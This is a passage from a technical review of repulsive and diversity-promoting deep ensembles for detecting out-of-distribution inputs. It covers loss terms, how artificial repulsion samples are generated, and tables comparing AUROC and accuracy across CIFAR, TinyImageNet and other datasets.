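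They also tried adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a penalty that other researchers had designed to make ensembles harder to fool with deliberately altered images. ADP tries to get round the conflict by removing the correct class from each member's prediction and comparing only what remains. On a picture of a cat, two members can both give "cat" 90%, while one puts the rest on "dog" and the other on "frog". They agree on the answer but have completely different second choices. ADP rewards

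α · H + β · log det(YᵀY)

Each column of Y holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. H is the entropy of the averaged wrong-class predictions, and α and β set the strength of the two parts. For two members, the determinant is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between their columns. The determinant is 0 if their second choices are identical and 1 in the cat example.

With full networks, ADP raised the ECE on ordinary test images from 0.023 to 0.032 but lowered it on the most heavily corrupted ones from 0.170 to 0.126. With BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, ADP lowered the ECE from 0.097 to 0.032 on ordinary images and from 0.285 to 0.171 on the most corrupted ones. So a penalty on training data can help when the members would otherwise be nearly identical. All these ECEs are somewhat lower than a deployed system would achieve, because Mehrtens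 and colleagues first rescaled the confidences at each corruption level using the labels of the test images. They also report that ensembles trained with such penalties are poor at detecting OOD inputs.

### Why large classifiers suffer most

Some of these differences come down to the size of the networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of three or four classifiers each. They used four penalties that could either encourage or discourage diversity on the training data, and started from the identity

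ensemble loss = members' average loss − diversity

Diversity here means the Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. It is zero if all members give the same prediction. More diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than the diversity does. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 90% and 60%, their average loss is 0.308, the diversity is 0.020, and the ensemble loss is 0.288. Two members that both give 90% have no diversity, but their ensemble loss is only 0.105.

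| Penalty | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages diversity | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Discourages diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

Calibration followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the strongest repulsion lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

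A large network gets most test images right with high confidence, and disagreement on those images can only hurt. A penalty that created disagreement only on mistakes would have to identify them in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which their penalties produced the most disagreement. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so they have more to gain when members stop sharing an error. Large regression ensembles can also benefit, as the argument predicts, because a predicted age has no upper limit like that of a probability, so predictions of 38 and 42 can average to a correct 40.

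These experiments tested only classes that the networks had learned, and the penalties acted only on training data, so the results don't rule out that pushing members apart on other inputs could help detect new classes. Abe and colleagues found no published method that significantly improved large classifiers through diversity without using additional data.

More recent results are mostly similar. In *VICAL* (2026), which studies training sets where some classes are rare, an explicit penalty raised diversity but made the ensemble worse, and reversing the penalty's sign helped. In *Virtual neural networks* (2026), which trains many small networks inside a single one, a diversity loss kept accuracy at chance level. However, according to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), explicitly encouraging diversity can help, though researchers still dispute whether large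 models need it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes finding a general way to encourage diversity as an open problem.

### Disagreement that cancels out

Members can also satisfy a demand for diversity without learning anything different. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied joint training, which minimises the loss of the averaged prediction instead of each member's own loss. By the identity above, this rewards diversity automatically. They made the reward adjustable:

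L = members' average loss − β · diversity

With β = 0 this is an ordinary deep ensemble, and with β = 1 it is joint training.

Suppose that in a regression task with squared error, one member predicts the true value plus a and another predicts the true value minus a. Their average is exactly right. The members' average loss is a² and the diversity is also a², so L = (1 − β)a². At β = 1, L stays at zero however far apart the members move. Above 1, moving them further apart lowers L without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for a wide class of losses, including the usual classification loss.

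They call such opposite errors "learner collusion" and found signs of it on four regression datasets. Diversity rose steeply as β approached 1. At β = 1, removing a constant offset from each member's predictions eliminated about half of the diversity. Dropping a few members at random then raised the error sharply, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled out. On ImageNet, joint training did worse than separate training with all eight architectures tested. Five networks of one common type reached 62.7% accuracy when trained jointly and 68.1% when trained separately.

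A repulsive ensemble is less prone to this, because each member keeps its own training loss and the push from a fixed-width kernel fades with distance. But constant offsets also count as distance between outputs. If one head adds a little to its score for "cat" on every image and another does the same for "dog", they move apart by a similar amount on training images and novel ones. This disagreement does little to distinguish the two kinds of image, so it would pull the AUROC towards 50%. The AUROC for Steger and colleagues' CIFAR-100 heads was between 46% and 58%. Removing each head's average offset and measuring the AUROC again would show whether the offsets are the reason.

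### Repelling gradients instead of answers

Training images can still serve as repulsion samples if the kernel compares something that the labels leave free, such as the input gradients in FoRDE, the method of Trinh and colleagues. Their results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet resemble those on CIFAR-100 (all figures are accuracy):

| Repulsion between | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
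|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deep ensemble) | 96.3% | 78.1% | 71.6% | 31.8% |
| Outputs | 95.8% | 77.1% | 70.2% | 31.1% |
| Input gradients, main directions favoured | 96.1% | 80.5% | 71.4% | 32.2% |

FoRDE thus avoids most of the loss of accuracy on clean images. A compromise between favouring the main directions and treating all directions equally was more accurate than a deep ensemble on both clean and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 82.1% on clean images and 55.3% on corrupted ones, compared with 81.8% and 54.3% for the deep ensemble.

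The choice of directions seems to explain only part of the gain on corrupted images, and the repulsion probably contributes too. When Trinh and colleagues gave an ordinary deep ensemble a prior that favours the same directions in its first layer, its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose only from 78.1% to 78.7%, compared with 80.5% for FoRDE. In another comparison, ten FoRDE members did at least as well on corrupted images as thirty ordinary ones. Since FoRDE takes about three times as long to train for the same number of members, the two ensembles take roughly the same time to train, but the smaller one needs less computation to run.

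There is less evidence on novel inputs. In a two-dimensional toy problem, FoRDE was the only method tested that was uncertain in every region outside the training data. Trinh and colleagues also trained ensembles on the features of a large pretrained image model, and FoRDE's members disagreed more on pictures from other datasets than the members of competing ensembles. That alone doesn't show that FoRDE is a better detector, because its members may also have disagreed more on familiar pictures.

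## How are the artificial samples made, and how do they enter training?

Training needs a second batch of inputs to push the ensemble members apart outside the training data. These inputs need no labels, because the repulsion term only compares the members with one another. Each method of making them assumes something different about what novel inputs will look like, but the training step is nearly the same for all of them.

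### One training step

1. Draw a batch of labelled training examples.
2. Produce a batch of repulsion samples in one of six ways:
   - draw every input value at random from its whole range;
   - add random noise to training inputs;
   - destroy whatever gives training images their label, for example by shuffling patches;
   - mix heavily distorted training images with computer-drawn patterns;
   - sample from a generative model, or from the sparse edge of a network's feature space;
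   - take unlabelled images from another dataset.
3. Run every member on the training batch and average their losses to get L_in.
4. Run every member on the repulsion samples and compute S, the similarity of their outputs or features.
5. Optionally, compute H, the entropy of the predictions on the repulsion samples.
6. Add up the total loss, L_in + γS − βH, with β = 0 if step 5 is left out.
7. Backpropagate the total and update every member.

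The factors γ and β set the strength of the two extra terms. The samples are used only during training, so the finished ensemble runs as fast as one without repulsion.

Comparing the members with each other slows training. Smerkous and colleagues timed five ResNet-18 networks on batches of 128 images. A batch took 75 milliseconds without repulsion and 163 with their feature repulsion. With ten networks, the times were 297 and 395 milliseconds. For TinyImageNet, they added repulsion only after the ensemble had been trained, in a further 30 epochs.

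### Random points from the whole input space

The least informed recipe presupposes only the range of each input value. Jain and colleagues use it in Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), a method for regression, which minimises

L_in − γ · E_Q[σ²(x)]

Here σ²(x) is the variance of the members' predictions at input x, and E_Q is the average over inputs drawn from a distribution Q. In MOD, Q is the uniform distribution over the permitted range of inputs.

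If four members predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at some random input, the variance is 0.05. When training rewards variance, the push on each member grows as the members separate, because the gradient of the variance is proportional to a member's distance from the average. A Gaussian kernel's push instead fades once members are far apart. Because the push from variance keeps growing, it is important that Jain and colleagues scale the inputs and targets to a fixed range. If predictions stay between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25.

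A short theorem supports choosing a uniform distribution for Q. Suppose the novel inputs could follow any distribution P, and measure how badly Q matches P by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over inputs from P. A uniform Q minimizes the largest divergence that any P can produce. With N possible inputs, a uniform Q gives each one probability 1/N, so the divergence is at most log N, which it reaches when P puts all its probability on a single input. Any other Q must give some input a probability below 1/N, because the probabilities add up to 1. If P puts all its probability on that input, the divergence exceeds log N. The proof for continuous inputs is similar but requires densities that stay within fixed bounds.

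The mildest worst case can still be very bad. Log N is 4.6 for a single input divided into 100 cells, but about 17,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that disagreement at the sampled points extends to the inputs between them. A few thousand samples leave hardly any gaps in one dimension, but in 3,072 dimensions practically every sample looks like static with an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so uniform sampling would almost never produce even a plain dark picture. Uniform sampling can still help, since MOD did best in the age-prediction test on photographs.

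Jain and colleagues recommend setting γ to the largest value that doesn't worsen the loss on held-out data from the training source. This rule needs no novel inputs, and it tends to give weaker repulsion as the training set grows. But it only guards against harm to predictions on familiar inputs. If repulsion on static had no effect on those predictions, the rule would allow a very large γ whether or not this improved detection.

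They also tested two refinements. One, MOD-R, gives less weight to random points that land close to training data, where the members ought to agree. Each point's weight is the sum of its squared distances to the five nearest examples in the current training batch, divided by the largest such sum among the random points. If the largest sum is 40, a point with a sum of 10 gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting would change little for noise images, because their squared distances from any given photograph typically vary by only about 2%.

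MOD-Adv instead searches for places where the ensemble members agree too much. It starts from a random point, takes one gradient step towards lower variance and applies the repulsion at the new point. The extra step can double the computing time, and Jain and colleagues used it only for regression with continuous inputs.

Mehrtens and colleagues adapted the idea to image classifiers and called the result Sample Diversity. For each training batch they generate an equal number of noise images, drawing every value uniformly between 0 and 1. They scale each member's logits on a noise image to length 1, place them side by side as the columns of a matrix Ỹ, and maximise

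log det(ỸᵀỸ)

with a weight of 0.5. ADP's penalty on wrong-class predictions uses the same determinant, but noise images have no correct class to leave out. For two members it is again sin²θ, with θ now the angle between their logits. The slope of its logarithm is 2/tan θ, which is about 20 at an angle of 0.1 radians, 1.3 at 1 radian and zero at a right angle. The push is thus strongest when the members are nearly identical, which is where a wide Gaussian kernel is weak.

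However, members can maximize this term without disagreeing. In a two-class problem, the logits (2, 0) and (0, −2) are at right angles, which gives the maximum reward, yet both members give the first class a probability of 88%. The redundancy in logits is minor for other kernels but matters more here because the term depends only on the angle. The determinant is also always zero when there are more members than classes, so five members can use the term with ten classes but not with two.

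### Training inputs with added noise

Adding noise to training inputs keeps the samples closer to the data. Training members to disagree just outside the training data is meant to make them disagree further away too.

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, build on an earlier regression method of this kind, called DENN. It first trains a reference network g on the training data. Each member fᵢ then minimises its squared error on that data plus

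(λ/|X′|) · Σ exp(−‖fᵢ(x) − g(x)‖² / 2δ²)

where X′ is the set of noisy inputs, the sum runs over its elements, λ sets the strength and δ is the kernel's width. The kernel compares each member with the reference network, not with the other members. This allows the members to train one at a time, which saves memory, but it doesn't ensure that they differ from each other. If δ is 1, g predicts 0 and two members both predict 3, each has a penalty of only 0.011, although they agree perfectly.

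According to Steger and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used a related method in 2019, drawing repulsion samples from a kernel density estimate of the training data. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the same as picking a training input at random and adding Gaussian noise to it.

A good noise level is hard to find for photographs. Faint noise leaves the object recognisable, so the label still applies and the repulsion conflicts with the classification loss, as it does on the training data. Strong noise produces static again. At any level, noise is also unlikely to move a picture towards another kind of picture, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given one, such as the direction from a cat photograph to a house number. The cosine between them is typically about 0.02.

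In robotics, researchers can alter the simulator instead of the inputs. Danesh and colleagues train several critics, networks that estimate the future reward of an action. They collect the repulsion samples by running the robot in a simulation with slightly altered physics, such as a different mass. If the critics disagree too much on a small dataset from the environment where the robot will work, the researchers widen the range of physical parameters, and the earlier repulsion samples become training data. This works if the real environment differs from the simulation in the parameters they chose to vary.

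### Training images that have lost their label

Adding faint noise to an image doesn't make a suitable artificial sample because the image still matches its label. To break that match, Steger and colleagues cut training images into patches and shuffle the patches at random. Shuffling preserves every pixel's value and the colours and textures within each patch, but destroys the overall shape.

Suppose a head has learned to recognise frogs partly by a patch of green. The green remains after shuffling, and repulsion makes the heads disagree about what it implies. Steger and colleagues argue that this discourages the heads from relying on features that don't indicate the class. Shuffling suits novel inputs that share textures with the training data but not shapes. It is less obviously suited to pictures of a new animal, where the shape is intact.

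A 2 × 2 grid of patches has 24 possible arrangements, one of which is the original, so shuffling leaves about 4% of the images unchanged and the members have to disagree about ordinary training images. A 4 × 4 grid has about 2 × 10¹³ arrangements, so an unchanged image is practically impossible, but each patch of a CIFAR image is then only 8 pixels wide and shows little more than a texture.

### Noise, lines and broken images together

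Smerkous and colleagues make about 30–40% of their outliers by applying a random sequence of blurring, warping, erasing, inversion and added noise to training images. They generate the rest from scratch, using lines, grids, Gaussian noise, and Perlin and simplex noise (random patterns that vary smoothly, like clouds). In colour images, the three channels sometimes get the same pattern and sometimes different ones.

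In the CIFAR experiments, each batch includes 48 of these outliers. The loss is

L_in + γ_ID · E(training images) + γ_OOD · E(outliers) − β · H(outliers)

where E is the hyperspherical energy of the members' features. The separate weights make it possible to push gently on training images and harder on outliers. For CIFAR, γ_ID was 0.5 and γ_OOD was 0.75, compared with a single weight of 1.0 in the version without outliers. The drawback is that someone has to tune these weights, β and the weight of each layer for every new dataset and architecture.

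The entropy term, whose weight β was also 0.75, pushes the predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities. This kind of training, known as outlier exposure, works with a single network. In an ensemble it can reduce disagreement, because members that all give equal probabilities agree perfectly. The repulsion acts on features, so it doesn't prevent this. Therefore, even if this recipe detects outliers well by entropy, that alone isn't evidence that the members disagree.

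Smerkous and colleagues say their outliers don't have to be near the training data, whereas DENN relies on samples at the training data's edge. They support this partly with a two-dimensional toy problem, in which they placed the outliers in a frame around the data. A few dozen images per batch can't surround a set of photographs in 3,072 dimensions that way, so the toy problem doesn't show that the claim holds for images.

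### Generated outliers

A generative model can produce samples that look much more like real photographs. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, used one with ensembles, though not to detect OOD inputs. They studied networks that learn an easy cue, such as colour, when a harder one, such as shape, predicts the label just as well. The two cues always occur together in their training images. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on the same images, and it also produced new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart in the training data had.

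They stored 3,000 generated images and trained ensembles of 100 networks to classify the real images while disagreeing on the generated ones. They tried five measures of disagreement. Four reward distance between the networks' predictions, and the fifth reduces the statistical dependence between them, so that one network's prediction reveals little about another's.

The results depended on how long the diffusion model had trained. At first it produced many new combinations but poor images. Later the images improved and new combinations became rarer, until it reproduced the training data almost exactly. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, images from the earliest stage did little to diversify the ensemble, and images from a model trained too long were also less effective. The best stopping points ranged from 100 to 1,200 epochs across three datasets. With images generated at these points,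 ensemble diversity was almost always within 5% of that produced by real held-out images.

On the coloured shapes, increasing diversity lowered the members' average accuracy on data like the training set from 100% to between 76% and 92%, depending on the measure. The generated images still contained familiar shapes and colours, so some members had to change how they used these features. An OOD detector would need generated images that belong to no known class.

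Researchers have developed several ways to make such samples, but they designed them for single models. VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis), from 2022, generates features instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, draws samples from the sparse outer part and trains the model to treat them as outliers. When there are many features, these samples are only slightly farther from the class centre than typical draws. With 640 features, a typical draw from a Gaussian lies about 25 standard deviations from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 28 away.

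*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) treats very similar samples as familiar inputs. The edge of a class is uncertain enough that one method can treat a kind of sample as familiar while another treats it as an outlier. For its outliers, *Know Your Space* uses medical images damaged either by strong distortions and a shuffle of 16 patches, or by large random filters. It reports that feature-space outliers vary too little, and that its combination of familiar samples and damaged images beat VOS on all ten of its medical datasets.

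Feature-space samples pose a further problem for an ensemble of separate networks. Each network has its own features, so the members share no input on which to compare them. A last-layer ensemble avoids this because all its heads receive the same features, so the samples could go straight into them.

Another solution is to turn the features back into images. *BOOD* (2025) does this with a text-to-image diffusion model, replacing the class name in the prompt with a synthetic feature vector. It then trains a single classifier with an extra loss that separates real from generated images by their energy, −log Σ exp(logit), which is low if at least one class has a high logit.

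Text prompts can also name unfamiliar objects directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) train a system that locates objects for self-driving cars. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them into street photographs. Sometimes it painted another car where they had asked for a penguin, or added nothing. A second model checked each result, and the researchers restored the original picture wherever a familiar object had appeared, which left 11% fewer outliers than attempts. Repulsion would need the same check, because otherwise the members would be trained to disagree about familiar objects such as cars.

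Language models can also write artificial OOD samples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write them for several tasks, including classifying toxic comments. For near OOD text, they included examples of the training data in the prompt. For far OOD text, such as mathematics problems, the model first wrote a few examples and then imitated them. After removing poor and repetitive texts, they trained a single classifier with an extra class for OOD inputs.

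The images and texts from these methods could serve unchanged as repulsion samples, because repulsion needs no labels. Only the loss would have to be different.

### Borrowed datasets

The most informed method uses real images from other datasets. Steger and colleagues use EMNIST for models trained on MNIST, and CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or Textures for models trained on CIFAR-10. Unlike noise or shuffled patches, these images have natural edges and lighting, and most show whole objects. They are still only stand-ins for real out-of-distribution inputs, because what a dataset's makers chose to collect may be quite unlike the inputs a deployed system receives.

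The borrowed images can also overlap with the training classes. EMNIST contains digits as well as letters, and TinyImageNet contains cats, frogs and cars, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Unless these images are removed, the ensemble members are trained to disagree about familiar objects. Specialised fields may have no suitable images to borrow. Narayanaswamy and colleagues built their outliers from medical training images because varied, carefully selected outlier collections aren't always available.

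Testing the ensemble on images from the borrowed dataset would show only that it had learned to recognise that dataset, so the useful tests use images from other datasets. The table shows where each recipe is most likely to fail these tests.

| Recipe | Assumption about novel inputs | Main cost beyond the extra passes | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random values | They could be anything within the permitted range | Almost none | Anything with structure, including all photographs |
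| Training inputs plus noise | They lie near the data, or disagreement spreads outwards from its edge | Finding a suitable noise level | Clean pictures of new objects |
| Shuffled patches | They share textures with the training data but not shapes | Choosing the patch size | New classes with intact shapes |
| Distorted images and drawn patterns | They look broken or artificial, or disagreement spreads to those that don't | Tuning several weights | Clean pictures that resemble the training data |
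| Edge of feature space | Their features lie just outside a known class | Fitting the distributions; members must share features | Inputs whose features fall inside a known class |
| Generative model | The generator can produce something like them | Training or running the generator, and checking its output | Whatever the generator or the prompts leave out |
| Borrowed dataset | They resemble the borrowed images | Finding a dataset and removing overlaps | Other kinds of image, such as those from a new sensor |

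## How closely must the samples resemble the novel inputs met in use?

A short calculation for linear heads on a frozen network illustrates how far disagreement can spread from the samples to other inputs. It doesn't come from the papers.

Take a single class. Head i turns an input's features φ into a score wᵢ·φ, where wᵢ is its list of weights for that class (the added constant doesn't matter here). The variance of this score across the heads is

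φᵀΣφ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. It describes how much the heads differ along each direction in feature space.

When repulsion acts at a sample with features φₛ, the repulsion term depends on head i only through the score wᵢ·φₛ. The gradient of that score with respect to wᵢ is φₛ, so repulsion moves the weights only along φₛ. With many samples, it can move them only along linear combinations of the samples' features.

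Suppose repulsion has raised the variance to 4 along one direction, which the samples contain, while it is still 0.01 along a second direction at right angles to the first. A novel input has features of length 1 that lie in the plane of these two directions, at an angle θ from the first. The variance of its scores is 4 cos²θ + 0.01 sin²θ:

| Angle from the samples' direction | Variance of the heads' scores |
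|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 |
| 30° | 3.00 |
| 60° | 1.01 |
| 80° | 0.13 |
| 90° | 0.01 |

When the features of a sample and a novel input are 60° apart, disagreement on the novel input is still a quarter of its full value, and at 90° the sample has no benefit. So a sample doesn't have to look like the novel input, but the network has to give the two partly similar features.

A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has only 512 features, and a borrowed dataset has thousands of images, so real samples together contain at least a little of almost every direction. Sample sets differ in how much of each direction they contain. Detectors also use the mutual information of the predicted probabilities, which is related to the variance of the scores but not identical to it.

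The calculation also suggests that repulsion can do harm when familiar images share some features with the samples. For example, a familiar image at 80° from the samples' direction would have thirteen times the variance of a novel image at 90°, so the detector would rank the familiar image as more novel. The classification loss counteracts this by pushing the heads towards the same label on familiar images, but it may not remove the difference completely.

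### Which samples help with which inputs

Steger and colleagues tested the spread of disagreement directly. They put ten linear heads on a frozen ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10, took the repulsion samples from each of five sources in turn, and tested each version on six kinds of novel input. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over five runs. Each column after the first two gives the results for one source of repulsion samples.

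| Novel inputs | No repulsion | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Textures | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 89.0 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Places365 | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 88.5 | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| Textures | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| House numbers | 93.1 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 95.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
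| Noise | 95.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.7 | 100.0 |

Badly chosen samples made detection of other kinds of input worse than using no samples. Repulsion on house numbers lowered the AUROC on all five other kinds, by almost 6 points on Places365. Repulsion on noise also lowered it on all five other kinds, by more than 5 points on Places365. Each version detected the kind of input used for its repulsion almost perfectly, so the drop would not have shown up in a test on that kind alone.

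Transfer was also asymmetric. Repulsion on textures raised the AUROC on house numbers from 93.1% to 95.9%, but repulsion on house numbers lowered it on textures from 91.2% to 90.5%. Steger and colleagues found the same asymmetry with three other base networks. A single direction per dataset can't explain this, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever dataset is used for repulsion. Textures may cover more directions. If half the texture images lie along direction 1 and half along direction 2, while all house numbers lie along direction 1, then repulsion on textures raises the variance along both directions, which covers every house number. Repulsion on house numbers raises it only along direction 1, so it doesn't help with the textures along direction 2.

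CIFAR-100 was the only source of samples that helped on every kind of input. With these samples, ten lightweight heads did better than an ordinary ensemble of five complete ResNet-18 networks on everything except noise. Surprisingly, training on CIFAR-100 samples led to better detection of TinyImageNet images than training on TinyImageNet samples, at 91.4% compared with 89.7%. CIFAR-100 samples also worked better on the other three networks, though sometimes only slightly.

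There are at least two possible reasons, neither of which Steger and colleagues tested. One is that TinyImageNet's classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10. The other is how the images were made. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web pictures, so they differ mainly in what they show. TinyImageNet's makers shrank their photographs separately, which can leave slight traces in the pixels. Heads could learn to disagree on images with these traces, which wouldn't help with images that lack them.

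Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably chance. The table has no error bars, but a similar experiment with a larger network reports standard deviations over ten runs. Without repulsion, these were 2.5 points on house numbers and about 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The drop of 0.7 points on house numbers with TinyImageNet samples could therefore easily be chance, while the drop of 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 with noise samples is less likely to be.

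Results from the larger network also show that sharing pixels with the training data isn't enough. With one of the two patch settings, repulsion on shuffled CIFAR-10 images lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 89.8% to 82.1% and on house numbers from 92.6% to 77.9%, even though calibration on familiar images improved slightly. The samples may have been too close to the training data in feature space, causing the ensemble members to disagree on familiar images too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with CIFAR-100 as the training data, the same setting raised the AUROC on textures from 85.6% to 90.2% and left it almost unchanged on house numbers.

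When CIFAR-100 was the training data, borrowed images mostly helped with far OOD inputs:

| Novel inputs | No repulsion | Repulsion on TinyImageNet | Repulsion on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 82.5 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
| Places365 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 76.5 |
| Textures | 85.6 | 90.4 | 97.1 |
| House numbers | 85.9 | 94.3 | 96.2 |

Repulsion on TinyImageNet samples didn't help detect TinyImageNet test images, even though the two were about as similar as they could be. The familiar and novel images are both everyday photographs and share many kinds of object, so the frozen network may give them nearly the same features, which linear heads couldn't separate.

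People's idea of resemblance can also be a poor guide to which samples will help most. In an experiment with ambiguous digits as the familiar data, Steger and colleagues tested how well a ResNet-18 with linear heads detected images from EMNIST, which are mostly handwritten letters. Without repulsion, the AUROC was 84.4%. Repulsion raised it to 97.4% with Japanese characters as samples and 93.6% with pictures of clothing, but only 88.4% with Omniglot's handwritten characters, which most people would probably have said resemble EMNIST more than clothing does.

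### Can the samples be far from the training data?

Smerkous and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that their distorted and computer-drawn outliers work very well even when they are far from the training data. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of their ensembles of five complete ResNet-18 networks, with predictive entropy as the score.

| Training data | Novel inputs | Plain ensemble | Feature repulsion on training images | Feature repulsion with artificial outliers |
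|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 89.6 | 91.2 | 99.4 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 89.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 69.0 | 70.7 | 90.9 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 87.6 |

These gains are large, and nearly all of them appeared only when the outliers were added. But accuracy fell by about one point on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

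Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers are about different distances. The claim by Smerkous and colleagues concerns the distance between the samples and the training data, while the transfer table of Steger and colleagues mainly shows that the distance between the samples and the novel inputs matters. A sample can be far from the training data and close to the novel inputs. Cloud-like noise looks quite like some surface patterns, and the outliers brought the largest gain on textures, 22 points over the plain ensemble. Drawn lines and grids also have something in common with digits on a plain background. Steger and colleagues' results also partly support the claim by Smerkous and colleagues, since textures were useful samples for CIFAR-10 even though they look nothing like animals or vehicles.

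The two papers' results are harder to reconcile when CIFAR-10 is the training data and house numbers are the novel inputs. Noise samples lowered the AUROC from 93.1% to 89.7% in one paper, while noise, drawings and broken images raised it from 96.2% to 99.9% in the other. Both papers used the same test set, so its distance from CIFAR-10 can't explain the difference.

The samples may explain some of the difference. Steger and colleagues used only random noise. Smerkous and colleagues also used drawn patterns and distorted training images, so not all of their samples were far from the training data.

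The studies also differ in which layers could change. Steger and colleagues froze the base, which fixes every angle in the calculation above. Smerkous and colleagues trained the whole network, so the features could change as well as the weights applied to them. The network might learn a feature that responds to any picture without a recognisable object. A novel input that activates this feature would move closer to the samples, perhaps from 90° to 60°, and its variance would rise about a hundredfold. If this happened, the choice of samples would matter less when the whole network is trained.

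Smerkous and colleagues' entropy term could also account for part of the gain by itself, since entropy is the score in the table. But detection by mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, improved too, at least in their smaller experiment with digits and clothing. Its AUROC was 96.1% for the plain ensemble, 98.9% with feature repulsion on the training images, and 99.7% with outliers as well.

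The evidence on near OOD inputs is weaker. When Smerkous and colleagues trained on the CIFAR collections, they used only house numbers as novel inputs. Their nearest test used TinyImageNet for training and the CIFAR collections as novel inputs, and the AUROC stayed below 90%. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the training and novel images both include cats and cars, but the test counts a CIFAR cat as novel. A detector that flags the cat must be responding to something other than its class. CIFAR images are half as wide as TinyImageNet images, so they look blurred when enlarged to the same size, and blur was one of the distortions in the outliers. If the researchers enlarged the CIFAR images, the networks could have detected the blur.

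It seems that drawn patterns and broken images can be enough to detect house numbers and textures, provided the whole network is trained. Nobody has yet shown that they are enough to detect a clean photograph of a new kind of animal.

### Closeness or variety?

CIFAR-100 photographs resemble CIFAR-10 photographs and are also varied, with 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. House-number images have neither property, so the transfer table can't show whether resemblance or variety matters more.

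The studies that help to separate them all trained single models, rather than ensembles, to recognise outliers or to be unsure about them. The argument about directions still applies, because any loss computed on a sample moves the weights of a linear output layer only along that sample's features. The effects could differ in size for ensembles.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, varied the number of outliers and the number of outlier classes separately. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and took outliers from a lower-resolution version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Keeping all the classes but only 10% of the images, about 128,000, made little difference. Keeping the total at 10% while cutting the classes from 1,000 to 100 made detection clearly worse, both for their own method and for the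 others they tested.

They also prove a theorem to explain this. Suppose that ten kinds of novel input are equally common and the outliers cover three of them. A detector that is right about all the outliers could still be wrong about the other seven kinds, so its worst-case error on novel inputs is 70%. Adding outliers of two more kinds reduces the worst case to 50%. Every detector that is right about the larger set is also right about the smaller one, so enlarging the set can rule out bad detectors but cannot raise the worst-case error.

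The theorem compares a set of outliers only with a larger set that contains it, so it can't rank CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet. It also concerns only an upper limit on the error. By the same reasoning, this limit is no higher with any genuine outliers than with none. Steger and colleagues still found that noise and house numbers made detection worse, which is consistent with the theorem because a model trained without outliers may do much better than its worst case.

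When the novel inputs are unknown, a more varied set of samples is also more likely to include something close to them, so variety and closeness don't really conflict. In the linear calculation, a more varied set covers more directions.

A second experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how the two can help with different inputs. They trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. The table gives the share of novel inputs the detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

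| Training | Near OOD inputs missed | Far OOD inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Outlier exposure with mixed outliers | 59.8% | 48.6% |

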